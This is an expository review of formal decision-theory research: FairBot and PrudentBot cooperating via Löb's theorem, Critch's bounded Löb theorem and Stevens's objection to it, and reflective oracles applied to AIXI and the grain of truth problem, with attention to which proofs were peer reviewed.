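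Differences in programming language no longer matter. The two FairBots can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument above.

### PrudentBot and the wider family

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues dispute the idea that FairBot is right to be kind to a trusting opponent. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs it plays the part of CooperateBot. Yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

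Their second program, PrudentBot, defects against CooperateBot. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot passes, since there can be no proof that DefectBot cooperates unless Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't establish that no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1 for this test, which is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The remaining condition is the same as FairBot's, and Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation, both with FairBot and between copies of PrudentBot. PrudentBot is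 also unexploitable. If it used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Bárász and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts, either towards it or towards certain simpler agents. The outcome of a match between two modal agents can be calculated from their defining formulas, without searching through proofs, using provability logic, the branch of logic that studies statements such as "if P is provable, then P is true". Two of the six authors wrote software to do this calculation and used it to check the paper's results.

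Bárász and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs its reference to DefectBot, or something like it, to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose that a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. The agent's formula can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with the agent, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

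Bárász and colleagues did not find a best modal agent, and they give several reasons why it is hard even to define one. An opponent can punish any feature that a program's author likes. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes PrudentBot for sensibly defecting against DefectBot. Other opponents use complicated conditions to delay cooperation. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with some of these opponents, but they omit the proof and give only a hint in a footnote because the full version had become too long.

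### What the workshop reviewers received

The 2014 workshop paper is close to the first half of the preprint. LaVictoire and colleagues keep the theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot, with proofs in nearly the same words. They drop the discussion of optimality and the general theory of modal agents, including the proof that PrudentBot needs its test involving DefectBot. They also present the result a little differently, as a way for programs to cooperate without prior arrangement between their authors.

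The reviewers thus had complete proofs of the two main theorems, which are short enough to check in an afternoon. A reader who accepts Löb's theorem can verify the FairBot result from the five steps above. The longer preprint does not seem to have been peer reviewed. Critch, in his 2019 journal article, and Oesterheld, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), both cite it as an arXiv preprint. Oesterheld adds that a version with the authors in a different order appeared at the workshop. The general theorems about modal agents therefore rest on the preprint's proofs and the authors' own software.

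Both 2014 papers also make a claim that their reviewers could not have checked from the text. No one could run FairBot as defined above. If there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, FairBot's search through all possible proofs never ends, so it never defects. LaVictoire and colleagues get around this by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. Bárász and colleagues treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic.

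Both groups say the simplification is harmless because logicians already know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. They write that a reader could use these versions to construct programs that halt and for which all the theorems still hold. Neither paper states or proves such a version.

According to MIRI, some readers objected to the infinite methods and worried that some results would not carry over to finite computations. Critch had similar doubts. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post about his first draft, he recalls that several people had told him they expected the finite version to work, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He suspected that nobody had written one up because the proof was hard or the claim was false.

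Critch knew that the logician Pavel Pudlák had studied proofs of limited length. But the statements Critch needed to prove about these programs often referred to the length of the proofs themselves, and Pudlák's results did not quite cover this case. Critch writes that if they had, he could probably have cited Pudlák and finished quickly. The 2014 paper was right about FairBot, but the result it relied on was not available in the form it needed.

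### Proofs of limited length

Critch's version of FairBot takes a number k and searches for a proof, shorter than k characters, that the opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The program always halts because only finitely many texts are that short. Critch counts characters because a proof with few lines could still contain a line too long to fit on any computer.

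If k is very small, the program can't complete any proof and always defects. But a large k isn't obviously enough for two FairBots to cooperate. The proof that they cooperate includes k, because k is part of their code, so raising the limit also makes the proof longer. The proof might always be just over the limit.

To deal with this, Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for a whole series of statements p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on. For the FairBots, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Write □[n]P for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let f(k) be the length allowed for proofs of p(k). As before, ⊢ means that the formal system proves what follows. The parametric bounded Löb theorem states that there is a number k̂ such that:

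If ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

then ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

If the system proves that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof within the length limit, then it proves p(k) itself for every large enough k.

The theorem requires a formal system that can represent every computable function. Its notation for numbers must be compact, so that a number k takes roughly as many symbols as it has digits. The system must also allow abbreviations, so that a proof can introduce a long number once and then refer to it by a short name. Peano Arithmetic meets these conditions if its numbers are in binary notation and abbreviations are allowed. The function f must also be computable and grow fast enough.

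If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can also prove that such a proof exists, but this second proof is longer. How fast f must grow depends on how much longer it is. Critch requires f(k) to outgrow the length of the second proof when the first has about as many characters as k has digits. Encoding proofs efficiently as numbers keeps the second proof shorter.

A made-up example shows why the limit usually leaves plenty of room. Suppose k is 10^100, which has 333 binary digits. Suppose also that the original proof is a hundred times that long, or 33,300 characters, and that the length of a proof that it exists is the fourth power of that number. The second proof is then about 10^18 characters long, far below the limit of 10^100.

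### How the proof works

Critch follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of the length of each step. He first generalizes the diagonal lemma, which ordinarily produces one self-referring sentence, so that it produces a formula with a free variable k. A single argument then covers all values of k. Without this, he would need a separate proof for each k and would have no control over how the lengths grew.

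The proof uses a second length limit, g(k), which grows faster than the number of digits in k but slowly enough that reasoning about proofs of length g(k) fits within f(k). The generalized lemma gives a formula S(k) that is provably equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose that S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can prove that this proof exists, and it can combine that fact with the definition of S(k) to prove p(k).
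2. For large enough k, the resulting proof of p(k) is shorter than f(k) characters. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true.
3. So for large enough k, if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. This is what S(k) states, so the system has proved S(k) for all large enough k.
4. The proof in step 3 covers all these values of k together, so its length is fixed. To get a proof of S(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines that mention k, and their length grows only with the number of digits in k.
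5. For large enough k, this proof of S(k) is shorter than g(k) characters. Step 3 then gives p(k).

For two FairBots with the same limit k, f(k) is k. By definition, they cooperate if there is a proof of at most k characters that they cooperate. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for every k above k̂.

Two programs with different limits need a further adjustment. Suppose that one FairBot has a limit of m and its opponent a limit of n, where n is vastly larger. The opponent's code contains the number n, and if n is large enough, a proof of m characters won't even have room to write it down. Critch therefore lets the search limit increase with the length of the opponent's code. He calls a program A with limit k G-fair if the following statement is provable for any opponent:

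□[k + G(length of the opponent's code)] (the opponent cooperates with A) → A cooperates with the opponent.

G is an increasing function that sets how much extra length the program allows. By Critch's cooperation theorem, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if G grows fast enough, proofs are encoded efficiently enough, and both programs' limits are large enough. The two programs may be written by different people and work in different ways. As in the 2014 proof, the argument starts from the statement that both programs cooperate. A short proof of that statement would quickly yield a proof about each program that the other could find in its search, so a Löb-style argument applies.

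G-fairness requires a program to cooperate when it finds a suitable proof, but allows it to cooperate at other times too. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair, although any opponent can exploit it. To be unexploitable, a program must also defect when it finds no proof, as FairBot does.

PrudentBot is not G-fair. It defects against CooperateBot even after finding a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, because CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's other test. The 2014 paper had said that all its theorems would hold for programs with finite limits. Critch's theorem confirms this for FairBot but doesn't cover PrudentBot.

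### How large is large enough?

The theorem guarantees that k̂ exists but gives no value for it. The proof uses the phrase "large enough" several times, and k̂ has to satisfy all of these conditions. Its size depends on how the system encodes proofs, how long the fixed parts of the argument are and how quickly f outgrows the other lengths. Someone could calculate a value that works by choosing a particular proof system and writing out all the steps. Critch mentions a limit of 10^100 when he introduces the puzzle, but only as an example of a very large number.

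A programmer therefore can't tell from the theorem whether two FairBots with a limit of a million characters would cooperate. Running them would be a hard way to find out, because a FairBot that checked every text one by one would never finish in practice. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 texts of just 1,000 characters. A cleverer search might find the proof quickly, since its general outline is known, but the theorem concerns only whether a short enough proof exists.

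Bárász and colleagues were similarly cautious about applications in 2014. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and mention that their setup involves perfectly reliable exchange of source code and potentially enormous computations.

### Stevens's objection

In July 2016, Patrick Stevens raised a different worry about k̂ in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*. He accepted that the theorem might be true and the proof correct, but argued that k̂ might not be an ordinary number. If so, the theorem would be useless to anyone writing a FairBot.

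His argument relies on the well-known fact that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers and also of some larger structures, called non-standard models. These contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra elements, each greater than every ordinary number. No set of axioms of this kind can rule the extra elements out. Stevens pointed out that if k̂ were an extra element, "every k above k̂" would include no ordinary number. Two real FairBots, which have ordinary limits, might then never find the proof they need. A non-standard model can also contain "proofs" that are infinitely long when viewed from outside the model, and no real program could find these.

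The objection fails because of where k̂ appears in the theorem. The words "there is a number k̂" come before the provability sign, so they are part of Critch's claim, not of what the formal system proves. They refer to an ordinary number, which could in principle be written out in digits, and the system proves a statement containing those digits. In a non-standard model, that statement also applies to the extra elements, but it still applies to every ordinary k above k̂. Stevens copies the theorem with k̂ in the correct place but then interprets all of it inside a non-standard model, including the part that is not a statement of Peano Arithmetic.

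For any ordinary k above k̂, Peano Arithmetic proves that two FairBots with this limit cooperate. Each FairBot performs a finite search and then stops, so if the two actually defected, a step-by-step record of the computation would give a proof of that in Peano Arithmetic too, making it inconsistent. So as long as Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the two programs cooperate when someone runs them.

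Even if Critch had proved something weaker, with "there is a number k̂" inside the provability sign, the objection would need the unusual assumption that Peano Arithmetic proves falsehoods about the ordinary numbers. Anything Peano Arithmetic proves is true in all its models, including the ordinary numbers, so an ordinary k̂ would have to exist. If Peano Arithmetic did prove such falsehoods, FairBot might not be safe from exploitation anyway. The practical problem is that k̂ may be an ordinary number too large for any computer.

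Stevens was responding to the fourth version of Critch's preprint. Critch posted a fifth on 24 August 2016, a month after the date on Stevens's note. In that version, Critch keeps k̂ outside the provability sign and doesn't mention Stevens in the acknowledgements. It is not clear whether Critch ever replied.

### From preprint to journal

Critch posted the first version on arXiv on 12 February 2016 and a second a week later. In his blog post he invited comments and said he would probably try to publish the paper within the next year. He posted a third version on 31 March, the same day MIRI (2016) announced the paper on its blog. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the article online on 2 April 2019, two years and seven months after the fifth version, and printed it in volume 84, issue 4. The article's permanent identifier includes the year 2017, which suggests the journal had accepted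 it, or at least begun processing it, well before publication.

The preprint's title ended with "Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents", which became "a Robust Cooperation Criterion for Open-Source Game Theory" in the longer journal title. Open-source game theory is the study of games between players that can read each other's code.

Critch also changed how he presented the work. The preprint's abstract refers to "powerful implications for the game theory of bounded agents" and contrasts the new programs with the fragile ones Tennenholtz and others had studied. In the introduction, Critch argues that neither classical game theory nor causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, can adequately describe programs that reason about each other's code. A FairBot benefits because its opponent predicts from its code, before it has made a decision, that it will cooperate. Critch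 also compares his simple examples to the ones Thomas Schelling used when he began to study nuclear deterrence.

The journal abstract is more restrained. Critch begins by saying that the article presents two theorems. The first, the bounded Löb theorem, is about formal systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and software that verifies other programs. The second, on cooperation, is about programs that use proofs to avoid exploitation. The reference list no longer includes Schelling or the work on causal decision theory. It adds George Boolos's textbook on provability logic, an earlier paper by Pudlák and a book on Metamath, a computer language for writing formal proofs. These changes suit a logic journal, whose referees could be expected to judge the theorems but not claims about nuclear strategy. The abstract does not give the exact conditions of either theorem, so it does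 not show whether the referees asked for changes to them.

With Critch's article, the claim about finite programs received the review it had lacked in 2014. Later researchers have built on both the 2014 and 2019 results. Oesterheld treats them as part of a line of research on cooperation that doesn't depend on identical code. He finds that two players' programs still cooperate when the players use different methods within this line of research. He also notes that none of the methods is enough to recover Tennenholtz's general theorem about the outcomes that program equilibria can reach in games with any number of players.

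## Reflective oracles at LORI, the AGI conference and UAI

Two FairBots can cooperate without simulating each other because each looks for one particular kind of proof. But an agent that wants the best reply to an arbitrary opponent has to predict what the opponent will do, while the opponent may be trying to predict the agent. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, that makes this mutual prediction consistent. Three refereed papers in 2015 and 2016 rely on it. MIRI released the first two in April 2015, before either had appeared at a conference, and announced them in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015).

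### Why two programs can't predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first player will choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But the first can predict that too, so it will choose tails instead. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so the two players can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions.

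As before, running the opponent's code doesn't help if both players do it. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help either. A player that uses one is no longer an ordinary program, so its opponent's halting oracle can't in general predict it.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose probabilities. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. But a game theorist must list the players in advance and treat them differently from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that models its opponents the way it would model rocks or clouds, as ordinary parts of an environment that runs like a program.

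### What the oracle answers

The programs in question can flip coins and can call an oracle, O. A query to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that outputs 0 or 1 and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It amounts to asking whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may call the same oracle, and may even ask about itself. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

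- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Each call is independent of the others, even when the query is the same.

The freedom to answer at random removes the contradiction. Take a program M that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite:

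M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and M would always output 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, so the oracle answers at random and M outputs 1 half the time.

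The right mixture depends on the query. If M's query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same argument gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.7.

A program can estimate the probability that another program outputs 1 to any desired precision by querying the oracle at successive thresholds. It can't always determine whether the probability exactly equals a given threshold, which a self-contradicting program would need to do.

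### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can give consistent answers about every program at once. This needs proof because changing one answer may change the behavior of many other programs.

They start with two infinite tables. The first gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each program, the probability that it outputs 1. The entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and at first they need not agree with each other. A set of rules then says which new pairs of tables may follow from a given pair:

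1. If the second table gives M a probability above p, the new answer to (M, p) is 1. If it gives a probability below p, the new answer is 0. If the two are equal, any probability will do.
2. A program that has just halted with output 1 gets the value 1, and one that has halted with output 0 gets the value 0.
3. A program that is about to take an ordinary step gets the value of the program as it will stand after that step.
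4. A program that is about to flip a coin gets the average of the values for the two results, weighted by their probabilities. A call to the oracle works the same way, with the weights taken from the first table.

A pair of tables is a fixed point if it can follow from itself. In such a pair, the answers match how the programs behave, and the programs behave as they would when given those answers, so the first table describes a reflective oracle.

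Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that a fixed point exists. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted successors of a pair also be permitted. Without the rule for ties, an answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability crossed the threshold, and there might be no fixed point.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. For such a program M, the second table gives a value between the probability that M outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0. In effect, the oracle divides the probability that M never halts between the outputs 0 and 1.

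Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any oracle and any set of queries, there is another oracle that is reflective on those queries and matches the original on all others. This is slightly stronger than proving that reflective oracles exist.

### How agents reach a Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that uses causal decision theory. The agent compares what would happen if its output were 0 with what would happen if it were 1. It uses the oracle to do this. It can't simulate both cases many times, since the environment may contain other agents that are simulating it.

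Suppose that outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1. Write u(0) and u(1) for the utility after each action, which may vary from one run to the next. Let E be a program that computes both and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent sends the oracle the query (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action. In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If these amounts have utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle therefore answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

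The same construction works when the environment contains several such agents. Each agent's version of E runs the whole environment, including the other agents, which call the oracle about their own versions of E. Because the oracle is reflective, each agent takes only actions that are best given the probabilities of the others' actions, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to answer both players at random with equal probabilities, so the players randomize even though neither is programmed to.

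Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so two of these agents would defect against each other, whereas two FairBots would cooperate.

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct a game whose equilibria supply an oracle's answers. The game has n(2B + 1) players for n queries about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on those same n queries. For each query, one player sets the probability of answering 1. Others copy that probability so that repeated calls are independent, and the rest play a variant of Matching Pennies that keeps the copies accurate. Any method of finding Nash equilibria will therefore also find the oracle's answers for a finite set of queries like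 this.

### What fitted into five pages at LORI

Fallenstein and colleagues describe the arXiv preprint as an extended version of the five-page LORI paper. Besides the definition and the equilibrium theorem, the preprint includes a discussion of related work, an appendix with the fixed-point proof, and another with the construction of oracles from games and a supporting lemma.

The cuts very probably included the fixed-point proof. When Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein needed it a year later, they cited the preprint's appendix, and cited the LORI paper for the general idea and its use in games played once. The equilibrium theorem takes only a few lines once the oracle exists, so LORI's referees could have checked it easily. It is harder to prove that the oracle exists, and everything else in this line of work depends on that result.

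### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The second paper applies the oracle to the best-known definitions of an ideal predictor and an ideal agent. Solomonoff's predictor guesses the next bit in a sequence, using as hypotheses all the programs that output an infinite sequence of bits. Each program starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−length), so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. As the bits arrive, the predictor discards programs that got one wrong and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. It considers environments that respond to its actions, weights them by simplicity in a similar way, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

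No computer can run AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not even limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converge on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. However, they found a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible.

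*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) deals with a different flaw, which is that Solomonoff's predictor can't consider hypotheses that contain a predictor as powerful as itself. It combines the next-bit predictions of every program, including programs that get stuck and never produce one, so it needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck as well. But its hypotheses are ordinary programs without a halting oracle. AIXI has the same limitation and can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, even though real agents live in a world with others about as capable as they are.

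A simple repair would be an oracle that reports a program's output, or gives an arbitrary answer if the program gets stuck. This fails because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite.

### An AIXI that can model itself

With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses can be programs that call the oracle. Each program takes the bits seen so far as input and returns the next bit. Queries now include this input as well as the program and the threshold.

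Some of these programs may get stuck, so Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replace each program M with a program N that halts with probability 1:

1. Set the threshold to 1/2.
2. Ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, and flip a fair coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, return the oracle's answer.
4. If it lands tails, move the threshold up or down according to the answer, to 3/4 or 1/4 the first time and by half as much each time after that. Then go back to step 2.

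Suppose that M always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1 at the threshold 0.5, 0 at 0.75, 1 at 0.625 and 1 at 0.6875. N therefore returns 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., the binary expansion of 0.7. If M sometimes fails to halt, N returns each bit at least as often as M does.

The reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor picks one of these halting programs at random, favouring short ones. It computes how likely the program was to produce the bits seen so far and keeps the program with that probability; otherwise, it starts again with another. Once it keeps one, it outputs whatever that program returns next. This has the same effect as updating the weights of all the programs by Bayes' rule.

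The procedure is itself a program that calls the oracle, so the predictor is now among its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state a theorem that the predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones in any environment that a program with the oracle can produce. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor eventually assigns each bit a probability of one half, which is correct because the environment has to break the tie at random.

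They define a reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of these worlds, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. They also acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. A real agent that predicts other agents will have to cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts, which the oracle removes.

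MIRI had first released the paper as a technical report. The table above counts the AGI version as a full publication, but that version doesn't prove everything it states. To act optimally, a reflective AIXI needs a way to find the best action using only the oracle. The AGI paper gives an algorithm for this but, according to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), no proof. Their paper *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, published at UAI a year after the AGI paper, supplies one.

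### The grain of truth problem

The UAI paper addresses a question from economics. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each one starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. This probability is called the grain of truth.

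The condition is hard to meet. Each player assumes that the others' strategies come from a certain class, then works out its own best strategy given its beliefs. If that strategy lies outside the class, the other players, who assume the same class, have given it zero probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best strategies of players who assume it.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these will want to defect just before the opponent does, which is also a strategy in the class. But adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. In its announcement of the paper, MIRI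 describes a player who thinks the opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat. The player's best strategy might be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then switch to tit for tat, and that combined strategy isn't in the class. Economists had also proved several results suggesting that no large class would work.

### The class that solves it

Leike and colleagues use the class of everything a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. Where a program might never halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability as before. The class is a solution partly because it contains every computable strategy, including randomized ones.

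The first is that the class contains its own Bayesian mixtures. A player's overall prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all the environments in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute this average too.

The second is that every environment in the class has an optimal strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. The program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but if two actions have exactly the same value, it could calculate forever without establishing that they are tied. Leike and colleagues therefore apply the method from the 2015 game theory paper. They construct a second program that outputs 1 with probability above one half only if the first action is better, and query the oracle about it. In a tie the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

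Together, these facts imply that a Bayesian player's best strategy is in the class, even if the other players are equally powerful Bayesians.

The earlier impossibility results don't apply because of how the oracle randomizes. John Nachbar's proofs assume, among other things, that for every randomizing strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only picks actions the first would take with at least some fixed probability. Some strategies in the new class have no such counterpart. One considers a different program in each round and uses the oracle to do the opposite of what that program would do, so it eventually contradicts every deterministic strategy in the class. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players fail to learn to predict each other if their payoffs are shifted by small random amounts, because exact ties then almost never occur and rational players stop randomizing.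 But the new class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary shifts like these.

### Approximating the oracle

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues show that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds up the answers in stages. At stage k, it has provisional answers to the first k queries, each a multiple of 1/2^k.

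To check these answers, the algorithm runs each program in the first k queries for k steps and tests whether the results conflict with the answers, which takes a finite amount of time. If there is no conflict, it looks for answers at stage k + 1 that refine the current ones. If no refinement works, it backtracks and tries different answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often, and each answer eventually settles. The settled answers form a reflective oracle.

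A reflective oracle therefore can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite. Such a program would always behave the same way, so randomizing the oracle's answer wouldn't avoid the contradiction.

Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but it depends on the earlier one. The search succeeds only if there is an infinite sequence of consistent refinements, and they show there is one by rounding the answers of a reflective oracle, whose existence they take from the appendix to the 2015 preprint. The UAI referees therefore saw a complete algorithm, but the argument that it works depends on a proof in an unreviewed text.

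### Learning an unknown game

A Bayesian player with a grain of truth may never reach an equilibrium if it doesn't know what game it is playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated Matching Pennies, where neither player knows the rules or even that there is another player. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could do much better by switching to tails at the right moments. But each player's prior assigns a high probability to never receiving reward again if it leaves its routine. Since the routine earns some reward, neither player deviates from it, so neither discovers that its belief is wrong.

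Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, updates its beliefs, and picks again. It sometimes tries things a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that each player is within ε of its best possible reward approaches 1. This holds in any computable environment, including competitive and cooperative games, and the strategies are limit-computable. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

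Players who know the game and each other's strategies do better. Leike and colleagues state that such players can all play optimally at the same time, even in situations that never arise.

According to MIRI, Taylor and Fallenstein developed the oracle and Leike led the work of applying it to this problem. The proofs are in several places:

| Result | Where the proof is |
|---|---|
| Some reflective oracle is limit-computable | The UAI paper, using the existence proof in the 2015 preprint |
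| A program with the oracle can act optimally in any environment in the class | The UAI paper |
| The class solves the grain of truth problem | The UAI paper |
| Players who know the game and each other's strategies can all play optimally | Leike's doctoral thesis |
| Players who learn well enough approach an equilibrium in an unknown game | Leike's doctoral thesis |
| Thompson sampling learns well enough | A separate UAI 2016 paper by Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter |

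The thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), appeared on arXiv in November 2016, more than four months after MIRI announced the UAI paper. The UAI paper contains the full solution named in its title but abridges its results about several players. Little is missing for the result about unknown games, because once it is known that each player learns to act optimally in its own environment, the rest of the proof takes only a few lines of standard probability theory.

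### The longer version

Leike, Taylor and Hutter later returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2024). The title page is dated September 2024, but they posted the preprint in August 2025.

Wyeth and colleagues correct a claim in the UAI paper about Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game whose rules the players know. The paper said that the 1993 theorem immediately implied that Bayesian players with the new class would approach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the theorem needs, and that it was wrong to say the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor, two of the four critics, wrote the UAI paper with Fallenstein.

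The missing proof requires a single prediction that gives every strategy in the class at least a fixed share of its probability. A weighted average of all the strategies is the natural candidate, but simplicity weights may add up to less than 1, and a program may be able to approximate them only from below. An approximation from below isn't enough to predict the next move, because that requires dividing by the probability of the moves so far. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that has access to its own source code and queries the oracle about its own earlier predictions. The oracle fills in any missing probability, so the program can safely divide by the result.

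Given this prediction, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In repeated Matching Pennies, Bayesian players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this striking because a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomize.

Wyeth and colleagues also extend the UAI proofs, which assumed only two actions, to any finite number of actions and to players with different sets of actions. This requires a stricter definition of the oracle, because its answers about the various outputs must now correspond to probabilities that add up to 1. They prove again that an oracle meeting this definition exists and that one is limit-computable. They also restrict the claim about Thompson sampling to priors whose weights add up to 1, since otherwise the player may fail to pick an environment.

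Reflective oracles have a new application to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later behavior and chooses the best next step given that prediction, rather than planning a whole course of action. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent belonged to the class of strategies it used to predict itself. They did not construct such a class, but the reflective oracle provides one.

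None of this had been peer reviewed when Wyeth announced it. In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, he calls the preprint a "journal version" of the UAI paper that is not in a journal yet "because peer review is slow". He also lists an erratum, a stray phrase in one of the appendix proofs. The preprint includes a complete existence proof for reflective oracles, so journal referees could finally check the step that the UAI proof took from the 2015 appendix.

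All these results assume that every player uses the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for players in general. The assumption matters in a game with two equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle has both keep left, and another has both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, one will keep left and the other right, each expecting the other to do the same, and they will crash even though each prediction is correct under the oracle used to make it. Limit-computability doesn't solve this, because two players who search for an oracle in different ways may settle on different ones. Wyeth and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

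## Self-trust in proof systems at the AGI conference and ITP

Unlike a reflective oracle, a program that checks proofs can be built, so MIRI's researchers also studied agents that change their own code only after proving that the change is safe. Such an agent has trouble approving even a copy of itself because of Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate.

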